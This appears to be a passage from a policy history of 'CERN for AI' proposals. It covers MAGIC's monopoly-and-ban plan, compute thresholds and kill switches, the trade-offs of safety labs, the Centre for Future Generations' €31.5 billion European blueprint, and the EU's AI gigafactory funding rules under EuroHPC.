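Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model with a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more people could afford to build one. Defenders would want to study such models before that happens.

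However, a clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff gains little from access to a language model. Ho and colleagues recognised that such obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access, and were unsure whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of aid would. They also saw that an AI system able to defend computer networks could probably attack them, and that distributing it widely would make it easier to steal. They proposed excluding governments likely to misuse the technology, but the Collaborative would then do little to reassure its members about those governments.

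### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed a much more drastic institution, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Like Hogarth's island, it would be a guarded laboratory with no commercial competitors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

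Hausenloy and colleagues argued that somebody had to watch each training run of an advanced AI model and be ready to stop it. The model might acquire dangerous abilities during training, so they thought it would be too late to test it once it was finished, as most regulators do with products. They argued that this supervision required a single, tightly controlled facility, and a ban everywhere else so that nobody could continue the same work unsupervised.

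MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they did. It would build a more capable model only after proving that the existing one was safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop development until someone found a better approach. A company that paused like this might lose customers to its competitors, but MAGIC would have no competitors.

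The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. All member countries would share the results. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough.

The plan depends heavily on the proof of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that safer designs were a theoretical possibility with little practical evidence behind them. If nobody can supply the proof, MAGIC will never get beyond its first models, and its main effect will be the ban. If its directors lose patience and continue without the proof, they will be doing what the ban was meant to prevent, and a dangerous system would be just as dangerous if an international organisation built it.

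Hausenloy and colleagues also conceded that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to guard.

### What the ban would require

The ban would apply to training runs of more than 10^24 operations. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for GPT-4, a run of that size would take 10,000 chips about four days and cost about $5 million. GPT-4 used about 20 times that many operations. Most AI projects, such as systems that detect fraud or read medical scans, would remain legal, but the ban would have covered many companies besides the three or four leaders.

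Governments would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse larger jobs, and would check that other governments did the same. They would also register advanced chips, and stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. This was plausible in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues quoted an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

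Enforcement would become harder every year. As researchers find better training methods, they can build an equally capable model with less computation, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. A lower limit would catch more harmless projects and require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that developers may learn to split a training run between several data centres, which would make it less conspicuous.

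A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), describes MAGIC as a "CERN for AI". Miotti wrote the paper for the Bletchley Park summit, although the current version is dated September 2025. Hausenloy and colleagues had already suggested a second, lower limit, above which national governments would monitor and audit training runs. *Taking control* is stricter, allowing a company to exceed the lower limit only after convincing a MAGIC-certified regulator that its model would be safe.

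Miotti also wanted a "kill switch", a set of procedures that would let officials quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would hold regular drills, such as asking OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Miotti hoped that one major country would adopt the limit first, that governments would discuss a treaty six months after the summit, and that most leading AI powers would sign it within another six months. Sanctions would put pressure on the rest. No country had adopted the limit by November 2024, a year after the summit, and the largest training runs of 2025 were more than 100 times the limit.

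Hausenloy and colleagues had deliberately left political feasibility aside. That is reasonable in a paper about how an institution might work, but the plan for MAGIC depends more on the ban than on the laboratory. Without the ban, MAGIC would be a slow competitor to the other frontier laboratories.

### Where MAGIC departs from CERN

In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Miotti called CERN "a precedent for how we can succeed with MAGIC". CERN is a precedent for governments jointly funding a laboratory and running it for the public good, but a poor one for a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues cited CERN's control of its own collider as an example of exclusivity, but CERN has the largest collider only because nobody else has paid for a larger one. The United States began building one in Texas, which broke no agreement with CERN, and gave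 up in 1993 because of the cost.

CERN's scientists also work much more openly than MAGIC's would. MAGIC's staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and each would know only part of the project. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and after leaving they would be barred from similar AI projects. Physicists who visit CERN go home with new results and colleagues, but a researcher who spent two years at MAGIC would be unable to continue her research afterwards.

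This would make recruitment harder. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis writes that CERN's refusal to be associated with military research helped it become a global centre. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that MAGIC's resources and reputation would attract the best people, and suggested a neutral location such as Singapore. But they accepted that security might require MAGIC to be selective about who could work there.

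As a compromise, they proposed that every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only a vetted group would do the most advanced research. CERN asks its members for money but does not restrict their physics at home. Under this proposal, a country such as Brazil would give up the right to train large models in return for a promise of future medicines and software.

Leaving MAGIC would also pose a risk that leaving CERN does not, because the departing country could start its own project, perhaps with scientists who knew MAGIC's methods. Hausenloy and colleagues did not propose rules for withdrawal or say how member states would vote.

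### One cluster of chips, four institutions

By February 2024, "CERN for AI" covered so many plans that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, sorted them by technical objective. A CERN for AI could provide computing for any large research project, train frontier models, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or focus on safety.

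If ten governments bought 10,000 chips of the kind that could train GPT-4 in about eleven weeks, they might use the chips in any of these ways.

| Objective | What the chips do | Main staff | Who has access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | 100 groups use 100 chips each | Engineers and a panel that selects projects | Groups that win a place | Users' papers, code and usually weights |
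| Frontier models | All the chips train one model at a time | Training engineers and security staff | Customers who send the model questions | Test results and some safety research |
| Public goods | Several teams train specialised models | Engineers, doctors and other specialists | Hospitals, public agencies and researchers | Most models, unless they have dangerous uses |
| Safety | Researchers test and examine existing models | Safety researchers, some with a second post at a company | Vetted researchers | Methods and findings, but not companies' weights |

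The cluster would seem very large to some of these users and small to others. A research group that used its 100 chips for a single year-long run would stay just below MAGIC's limit. The frontier team could train four models like GPT-4 in a year, but a run of 10^26 operations, which the largest runs exceeded in 2025, would take nearly 13 months. AlphaFold 2 needed fewer than 10^23 operations, which the cluster could perform in under ten hours. A public-goods institution might therefore run short of good data and medical specialists long before it ran short of chips. The safety researchers would depend mainly on their agreements with companies.

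A model built for a useful purpose may still be unsafe to publish. In 2023 an American executive order required reports on models trained on biological data once their training reached 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models, because such models might help someone design a weapon.

The frontier institution would have the hardest decisions about access. Sastry and colleagues suggested that it could keep the model weights and answer questions over the internet, or transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country. Every licensed organisation would then need extremely good security. The institution might publish a model's weights once stronger models existed, if the risk seemed low.

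One institution could also have several objectives. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, for instance, proposes one that would work on reliability research, large models, applications for society and new hardware.

### Safety research can help to build stronger models

Suppose researchers at a safety laboratory learn to identify the training examples that taught a model how to make a nerve agent. A company could remove those examples and train a safer model. But the same method might show which examples teach a model the most, and a rival could use it to train a stronger model with fewer chips.

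Hausenloy and colleagues saw this danger in their own plan. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller network, somebody outside could use it to make the largest networks much more capable. They wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that companies may do less safety research themselves if an international project does it for them. It recommends the same precautions as Ho and colleagues: joint appointments with companies, restricted membership and good security.

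Restricting membership conflicts with Ho and colleagues' aim of having many countries take part eventually, so that governments and companies around the world would accept the findings. A Chinese regulator has little reason to trust a safety test that Chinese scientists could not examine. The laboratory could reduce this conflict by opening its testing methods to everyone while limiting access to model weights and to research that would clearly make models more capable. Some discoveries will be hard to classify, but companies' own safety teams make such discoveries too, so the laboratory should be compared with research already under way.

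### One more competitor in the race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that countries racing to build AGI are likely to neglect safety and weaken regulation. It focuses mainly on the United States and China, but a public frontier laboratory could add to the competitive pressure. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) supports a joint project for countries that fear depending on the United States and China.

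If, to use invented numbers, five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their accidents are unrelated, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. A sixth, equally careful laboratory raises it to about 11 per cent. If its arrival makes the companies hurry and raises each one's risk to 3 per cent, the companies alone bring the total to 14 per cent, however careful the new laboratory is. But if it replaces all five companies and is as careful as one of them, the total falls to 2 per cent.

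Miles Brundage, who helped write both the Ho and Sastry papers, wants companies and countries to gradually combine their work in a single civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down whenever safety required it, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. His argument depends largely on whether existing projects would join.

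*A CERN for AI is a distraction* accepts that a merger combined with a pause would make AI safer, but considers it unrealistic. It argues that governments are more likely to get a new laboratory that trails the leading companies and does little for safety.

Sastry and colleagues thought countries could build trust by increasing their investments in matching steps. The more a country spent on the shared project, the less likely it would be to have an equally large one hidden at home. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes stages, starting with a pilot project and only much later absorbing other projects and making agreements with adversaries. Working in stages is easier than starting with a merger. But until the later stages succeed, the laboratory is one more competitor, and companies may refuse to hand over their most valuable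 work. The AI Safety Project largely avoids this problem because it would not train a rival model.

### Who controls a monopoly

If MAGIC succeeded, it would own the world's most capable AI, and nobody else could legally build anything similar. Sastry and colleagues warned that, in the worst case, an oppressive government might gain control of such an organisation. Even a well-run monopoly might miss many useful applications that competing companies would find. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

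Supporters can answer that the alternative may be a monopoly owned by one company or country. Sastry and colleagues argued that an international project, especially one with democratic members from every region, would have a better right to make decisions affecting everyone. This argument is convincing if a monopoly is coming anyway, but less so while several companies compete and customers can switch between them.

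As Chatham House notes, CERN's rule of one vote for each state helps to prevent any member from dominating it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would instead give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, on the assumption that it would not join with less. The United States could then win every ordinary vote alone and block any major decision, which would need two-thirds of the votes.

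Forethought proposes technical limits on this power. The project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founding members, and the leaders of each founding country could shut down the data centres. These safeguards might stop one government from seizing a model, but they would also let any founding member halt the whole project over an unrelated dispute.

Brundage relies more on openness. The project would keep its weights secret, but the public would know who could use a model and who could change its goals. Staff could report false statements by their leaders, and leaders who deceived the public would lose their jobs. MAGIC's threat of prison for revealing secrets would need an exception for such reports, but Hausenloy and colleagues did not include one.

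## 2024 and early 2025: the European Commission adopts the idea

On the morning of 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, published *Europe’s Choice* (2024), her programme for a second five-year term. In one sentence of it, she promised to propose a "European AI Research Council" that would pool all of Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The European Parliament re-elected her that afternoon by 401 votes to 284, Science|Business reported.

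In 2020 the Commission had asked for a "lighthouse centre" and CLAIRE had compared it to CERN, but now the Commission's president had made the comparison herself.

### A sentence with several owners

Von der Leyen put her promise in a passage about spreading digital technology through the economy, not in the next one, on research. Just before the promise, she pledged computing power for start-ups and industry within 100 days, and a strategy to encourage new uses of AI in factories and public services. She wrote that Europe already led in making AI safer and now had to become "a global leader in AI innovation". So although the council's name suggests science, she probably wanted it mainly to help European business.

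The council's name and the comparison with CERN also suggest different kinds of institution. The existing European Research Council, with a budget of more than €16 billion, gives grants to researchers and has no laboratory, whereas CERN builds machines that thousands of researchers share. A council modelled on the European Research Council might pay for two doctoral students in Marta's group in Lisbon, while one modelled on CERN might build a data centre that she could apply to use.

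Von der Leyen gave no budget, site or legal form. She did not say whether the council would train models, who could join it, or whether it would publish its results. She can't have meant "all of our resources" literally, since even CERN's members pay for their own physicists.

This vagueness let people with different plans claim the sentence. According to *Artificial intelligence in science*, the Commission's science advisers, who had recommended a distributed institute for scientists that April, counted the sentence as a direct result of their work. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG, 2024), a Brussels think tank, described it as a proposal for a "CERN for AI" to make Europe more competitive. That July, in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2024) tried to merge the advisers' institute, CLAIRE's plan and a fund for public digital infrastructure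 into one project. He presented it as a way to restore competitiveness and achieve "technological sovereignty", roughly, not having to depend on foreign technology.

### Draghi's economic case

In September 2023, von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to study Europe's competitiveness. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, her programme reflects many of his recommendations. But his report, which made the fullest argument for what she had promised, came out in September 2024, nearly two months after her programme.

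Draghi found that 73 per cent of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Only 11 per cent of EU companies used AI. He warned that Europe might come to depend completely on foreign models, including in banking, healthcare and car making. AI companies attracted $8 billion of venture capital in the EU in 2023 and $68 billion in the United States, according to his figures in HCSS's *Draghi Report Series*.

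His best argument for pooling was that Europe splits its public research money among many budgets. Most public research money in the United States comes from the federal budget. The United Nations University quotes him as saying that in the EU about a tenth comes from EU-level programmes and the rest from 27 national budgets, which do not consistently follow common priorities. If 27 governments each buy a small cluster of chips, they may together spend as much as one large buyer and still be unable to train a large model.

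Draghi's recommendation closest to von der Leyen's council was that the EU fund a rapid expansion of its computing infrastructure, connect public and private machines, and reinvest the returns in new capacity. A start-up that trained a model on a public supercomputer might, for example, pay with a share of its later income, so the shared computing would partly finance itself. Draghi also wanted a plan for AI in priority industries. ÖGfE's *Greater competitiveness and a new industrial strategy for Europe* describes his proposals to double the EU's research budget and to copy DARPA, the American agency for high-risk military research.

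SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* notes that Draghi praised CERN as a model of cooperation between member states. But in a passage that Roucher quotes in *Draghi report*, Draghi saw an opening for European companies in "selected segments" of AI, a narrower ambition than building general-purpose models to rival OpenAI's.

### Why competitiveness changes what an institution can publish

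Marcus had admired CERN in 2017 for sharing its results with the world. By 2024 the main argument in Brussels was that Europe needed its own AI. This motive was only partly new, because CERN's founders had worried about losing physicists to America, and CLAIRE had talked about European industry since 2018.

However, unlike CERN, an institution that exists to give European companies an advantage has a reason to keep some results to itself. If a public laboratory publishes a model that helps a German chemical company design better catalysts, the company's American competitor can download the same model, whereas Europe loses nothing when an American physicist reads a paper from CERN.

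Independence is a different aim and fits better with openness. A hospital in Porto that runs a published European model on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or California, and it loses nothing if an American hospital has the same model. Von der Leyen and Draghi argued for both aims together, so a council could have chosen either open or closed models and still been consistent with their case.

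### A €31.5 billion estimate

CFG published the most detailed plan on 4 September 2024, a few days before Draghi's report. *CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) gives the institution three purposes: to strengthen Europe's economy, to protect its security and to invent "trustworthy" AI, meaning AI that is safe, reliable and subject to public oversight. Juijn and colleagues worried that foreign companies could raise prices or withdraw their products. Apple and Meta had already held some AI products back from the EU.

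They advised Europe not to copy the American companies, which had more experience and would keep their lead in chips. The institution would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglected. One might combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, as De Raedt had wanted in 2018. Another might try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, and a third might study the calculations inside a network to learn why it gives a particular answer.

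The institution could also train large models of the usual kind, and Juijn and colleagues wanted it to have enough computing power to match the leading companies by 2026. They estimated that this would require 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
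| Connections between chips | €5 billion | 43 per cent on top of the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The total is €31.5 billion, which Juijn and colleagues gave as a range of €30 billion to €35 billion. Their stated assumptions imply about €0.9 billion for electricity and €5.6 billion for connections. These amounts differ from the ones included in the total, but the two differences almost cancel out.

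The institution would cost €10.5 billion a year, roughly seven times as much as CERN. It would have only slightly more staff than CERN, because nearly four-fifths of the money would go on chips, connections and buildings. The Centre for Future Generations says chips last about four years, so replacing them at the same price would cost more than €3 billion a year, about twice CERN's revenue.

Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take such a sum from the existing EU budget. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, spends less than €14 billion a year across all subjects. They suggested that the EU could borrow the money jointly, as it had during the pandemic, or that the Commission, governments and companies could each contribute. Companies would also bring data, experience of running data centres and skill in turning research into products.

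Juijn and colleagues acknowledged that private funding has drawbacks. A company that has invested €2 billion, for example, may want a model released before the safety researchers have finished with it. To prevent this, Juijn and colleagues wanted the EU to screen investors and the institution's leaders. They did not say how much private money they expected, what investors would get for it, or whether governments and companies would receive shares in the institution.

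### One place for people and up to five for chips

The chips would go to between one and five large campuses, because chips training the same model have to exchange data very quickly. If there were five campuses, each would have 40,000 superchips. Juijn and colleagues expected governments to push for a machine in every country and warned that this would waste public money.

The researchers would work together at a single "talent hub" in a different place. A data centre needs land and a reliable supply of clean electricity, while researchers tend to prefer a city with good transport and other employers nearby. Juijn and colleagues compared this to the United States, where many AI researchers live in California and use data centres in Arizona.

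They argued for the hub on the grounds that AI specialists are scarce and learn from one another when they live close together, as in Silicon Valley. They also wrote that CERN employs about 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists, which is misleading because most of the scientists who use CERN work for other institutions. CERN is therefore a better precedent for the data centres than for the hub.

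CFG's hub would employ its scientists, unlike the hub CLAIRE proposed in 2018, which was for visitors. That makes sense for a team that has to train a large model together over many months. It also brings back the science advisers' worry about drawing the best people away from their universities.

### Open rooms and locked rooms

Juijn and colleagues proposed two tiers of security, based on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 should stop an amateur, while level 5 might stop the most determined attack by a leading state. Most of the research would be done at levels 1 and 2 and would be open to outside partners. Work on dangerous models and cyber defence would need level 3, which should keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or level 4, which should stop most operations by the best state hackers. Employees doing this work would have to pass occasional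 tests of their honesty.

Suppose Marta, at a university in Lisbon, joins an open programme that studies how neural networks work internally. She can publish her findings and share them with a colleague in Beijing. Jonas works at the secure level on a model that can find weaknesses in electricity networks, so he can't take its weights home or show it to a visitor. CFG's design lets both of them work in the same institution, which a single laboratory with one set of rules could not do.

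Suppose Marta's group discovers how to train a strong model with half as many chips. The institution might want to move her work to the secure level, but by then her partners in three countries would know the method, and she might already have published part of it. The two levels work well when the leaders can tell in advance which research will be dangerous, but less well for basic research, which is valuable partly because nobody knows what it will find.

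Juijn and colleagues thought the models then available were probably safe to publish, but that some later ones might not be. The 2025 blueprint turned this into three stages. The institution would at first publish its models. If a later model could do serious harm if misused, the institution would license the weights to approved companies, which would help pay for further research in return. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and let customers send questions to them. The last two stages would make the institution less like CERN, which publishes its results.

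### A faster start than CERN's

CFG published the blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, in late January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres. The blueprint covers the questions about law and government that the first report had left for later.

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal forms of six institutions, including CERN. It recommended a joint undertaking, a body the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with partners. A joint undertaking can take money from governments and companies, sell products and set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while CERN took nearly five years.

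So CFG proposed a "CERN for AI" without a treaty like CERN's. It wanted governments to promise long-term funding, as CERN's members had done, but a joint undertaking would depend partly on the EU's budget negotiations. EuroHPC's recruitment record is also discouraging. By the end of 2023 it had 36 staff and was struggling to find specialists, while CFG's institution would need 3,000 people.

Representatives of the member countries would form the main board and set the strategy. Two boards of independent experts would advise them. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the research still served its original purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would help decide how the institution built and released large models. Companies could advise but not govern. The institution's leaders would make everyday decisions themselves, because CFG feared that governments would otherwise steer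 money towards their own industries.

The founding members would include the EU countries, Norway and the other non-EU members of the European Economic Area, and probably Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and use the secure research. Partial members would pay less and could use only less sensitive work. The main board could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology. CERN also has full and associate members, but scientists from its associate members can use its best machine. Under CFG's plan, American researchers, who are numerous at CERN, could take part only in selected programmes unless the United States joined.

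CFG modelled the research programmes on ARPA, as DARPA was originally known. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out, with great freedom to hire people and award grants. CFG would be satisfied if only one programme in ten reached its goal, provided that the successes were large enough. Sensitive programmes would employ their own staff in one place, while open ones could pay for teams at universities across Europe. This would help politically, because a country that failed to win the talent hub or a data centre could still receive research money.

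### Four institutions in one

The result would be a safety laboratory, a research hub for Marta and eventually a frontier laboratory. It would also be a compute pool, since CFG wanted it to rent spare chips to companies.

These parts would compete for the same machines. CFG reserved at least a quarter of staff spending and of computing power (50,000 superchips) for basic research, because it expected that quick commercial successes would otherwise attract the money. If nine programmes shared the other 150,000 superchips equally, each would have fewer than 17,000, and none could match a company that used 100,000 for one model. If all 150,000 were used for a single model, the institution would be betting on large models, although Juijn and colleagues had advised against trying to beat American companies at their own game.

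Another conflict is that the institution would rely on companies to report dangerous AI behaviour while building models to compete with them. The first report proposed a unit inside the secure area that would collect these reports and warn governments. Juijn and colleagues wanted to keep it separate from regulators so that companies would report honestly. But if Mistral, the French AI company, found a serious fault in its newest model, it might be more willing to tell a regulator than a rival.

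### Objections to the cost, focus and feasibility

Juijn and colleagues answered objections like Kimmo Koski's, that Europe should expand its existing supercomputers, by comparing numbers of AI chips. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers contained about 32,000 AI chips, many of them old, while Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million by the end of the year. The EU's new programme for AI computing would let a single site buy at most 5,000 superchips.

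They also called a large investment the "conservative option" because they thought most customers would choose the best model, so a project half the size might earn almost nothing. They illustrated this with a graph of invented numbers. Their argument assumes that a slightly weaker model has hardly any value, but a ministry that wants to keep its files in Europe might well accept one. They wrote that if the project failed, Europe could rent out the chips, though this would work only for the few years before the chips became obsolete.

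They supported the economic case with an estimate by the accounting firm PwC of what AI of every kind might add to the world economy by 2030, but they described the figure as the future size of the market for advanced AI. Europe's share would be much smaller, and Europe could earn part of that share by using American models well.

The sharpest doubts about feasibility were about whether Europe could catch up at all. Jesse Kommandeur, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, responded to Draghi that success would depend on whether member states could coordinate their computing. Even then, he was not sure that Draghi's measures would make Europe competitive, because the American and Chinese lead was so large. His colleague Sofia Romansky warned against assuming that AI would bring prosperity, and thought any benefits might take some time to arrive.

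CFG replied to such doubts in a passage of the blueprint against "defeatism". It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just built a strong model with far less money than its American competitors. DeepSeek owed much of its success to improvements in the later stages of training, so CFG argued that a newcomer with good ideas could still compete.

DeepSeek is an awkward example for a plan that costs more than €30 billion. Fraunhofer ISST's *Data sharing and AI competitiveness* drew the opposite lesson from it, that a team of about 200 engineers might meet Draghi's goals better than Stargate's "brute force". CFG maintained that money and chips still mattered, and leading companies' spending since then supports that view. But their spending also weakens CFG's own estimate, because the plan would spend about €8 billion a year on equipment, while Microsoft alone intended to spend $80 billion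 on infrastructure in 2025.

Unlike Nicole Grobert and her fellow advisers, CFG wanted a clear mission, but its sample programmes range from batteries and electricity grids to laboratory robots, health records and new chips. It defended this range by arguing that these areas would help one another, as when a better chip makes a larger model affordable, and that it would choose only projects that nobody else was likely to attempt. That rule would exclude work companies already do well but leave room for almost every branch of science.

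*Compute for Good* recommends a more cautious approach: using the EU's AI Factories, its upgraded supercomputing centres, as a pilot for a future CERN for AI. A pilot would cost little and could show whether researchers from many countries would work together on trustworthy AI. But with at most 5,000 superchips at a site, it could not show whether Europe could build and run a machine with 40,000, or recruit 3,000 specialists to work on it.

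## 2025 and 2026: the Commission applies the phrase to data centres and science funding

About two weeks after the Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint, von der Leyen attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments and companies. She compared her plans to CERN on both days of her visit. The blueprint had proposed a single institution with thousands of employees, but she announced a group of very large data centres.

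### Two speeches in Paris

On 10 February 2025 von der Leyen told European leaders and the heads of European AI companies, "Some time ago I launched the idea of a CERN of AI" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*), though Marcus and CLAIRE had made the case years before she did.

She said the comparison was meant to show the similarities with a successful model of cooperation, but that AI differed in needing more capital and in requiring companies to be "fully involved". She also promised that computing power in Europe would be a service open to all rather than "a monopoly of a few".

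The next day she addressed the whole summit. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) said, "We want to replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory in Geneva." She said CERN had the world's largest particle accelerator, and it let the best minds in the world collaborate. She wanted the same to happen in "AI gigafactories", the Commission's name for very large data centres built to train advanced AI models. Researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would work together there, and companies could pool their data.

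She called InvestAI, the investment plan she launched on the day of that speech, a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative* attributes the quotation to the speech, but "CERN for AI" does not appear in the Commission's text of it, so she may have added the phrase aloud.

In all three versions she described a shared pool of computing power. She compared it to CERN's shared machine and, more loosely, to CERN's role as a meeting place. She did not propose a treaty, a staff of scientists or a duty to publish.

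### What the €200 billion consisted of

Von der Leyen said she aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and InvestAI would "top up" their pledge with €50 billion. She did not say in the speech where that money would come from.

Only €20 billion of the €200 billion was for a new gigafactory fund, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). But Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reported that the EU had set aside the whole €200 billion to build gigafactories.

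EuroHPC gave much more precise figures on 30 July 2026, when it invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. The sums below combine EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) with its estimate of private investment.

| Who pays | Amount for all seven sites | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from its budget to 2027 | Up to €1 billion | Available |
| Participating countries, first phase | At least €1 billion | Some national budgets still unfinished |
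| EU, from its budget after 2027 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on a budget not yet adopted |
| Participating countries, second phase | At least as much as the EU | Indicative |
| Companies and investors | More than €20 billion | Hoped for |

The EU's firm contribution is a twentieth of the fund announced in Paris. Together with the matching national money, it gives seven sites a combined total of about €400 million a year for five years, roughly a quarter of CERN's annual revenue. If all the later public money arrives, the annual total will be about equal to CERN's revenue or somewhat higher.

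### Governments as customers

In January 2026, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which allowed EuroHPC to support gigafactories in two ways. EuroHPC could help buy the computers and own a share of them for at least five years, or it could promise to buy computing time on computers owned by others, which is the option it chose.

A consortium of companies, which may include public bodies, has to raise the money and build the site. It must start operating the site within 18 months of signing the contract. The EU and the participating countries begin to pay only once the site is operating, in instalments over five years. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the countries must at least match them. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building, the electricity and the staff.

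If a large site's computing equipment costs €1.2 billion in the first phase, 17 per cent of that is €204 million, so the EU can pay the full €200 million it has set aside for such a site, or €40 million a year. The host country pays the same. These public purchases cover a third of the equipment's cost, but the consortium must raise the whole €1.2 billion in advance and sell the rest of the machine's time to other customers.

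The 17 per cent limit may also keep down what the EU eventually spends. A large site can receive up to €1 billion from the EU over both phases, but only if it spends about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost "at least" €4 billion to €5 billion. The large sites will not qualify for the full amount unless they cost much more than that.

EuroHPC measures size in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as several. The four medium sites must eventually reach 75,000 units each and the three large ones 100,000, but they may open with 25,000 and 40,000. JUPITER, the most powerful of the existing AI factories, already has about 24,000. A medium gigafactory could therefore open with hardly more computing power than a machine Europe has today, and not reach the required size until the next EU budget.

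A complete large site would be useful for training. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-4, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks, while the 40,000 available at the start would take about fourteen. But companies had already passed that size in 2025, and these sites will probably not be ready before 2028.

### Who may use the machines

Marta, at her public university in Lisbon, could use the EU's share of the time free of charge if EuroHPC chose her project. So could small companies working on something new, and larger ones whose research already has EU funding. Users of this share must be based in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU programmes. An American university would not qualify, although it could send a physicist to CERN and von der Leyen had said that the talents of the world were welcome.

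EuroHPC may also hold a competition to give free computing time to teams that build open frontier models. The winners would have to make their models widely available to European researchers, companies and public authorities. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to CERN's duty to publish, but it applies only to the winners, and EuroHPC does not have to hold the competition.

For a very large training run, a consortium must make its best efforts to provide all the necessary chips together and give the run priority. This deals with the main difficulty of sharing out LAION's machine, but the consortium does not have to guarantee the chips, and paying customers will also be using them.

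On the large sites, 40 per cent of the public time is initially for ready-made services rather than training or research. These services, such as document analysis and translation, can be used by public offices and small firms without AI specialists of their own. On the medium sites the share is half. Such services may well help a town hall more than a new model would, but they have little in common with CERN's work.

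The rest of the time is for sale to customers anywhere in the world, including hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. EuroHPC lets these companies run and resell their share of the capacity without meeting all the conditions meant to keep a gigafactory under European control. The consortium must still screen everyone who uses the site, and the governments paying for it can refuse foreign customers on security grounds.

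Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable are probably the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. Operators of European data centres already prefer to lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because these contracts repay the investment sooner. Open Future also questions whether European researchers and companies will need machines of this kind and size, since building them in advance will push European AI towards large models.

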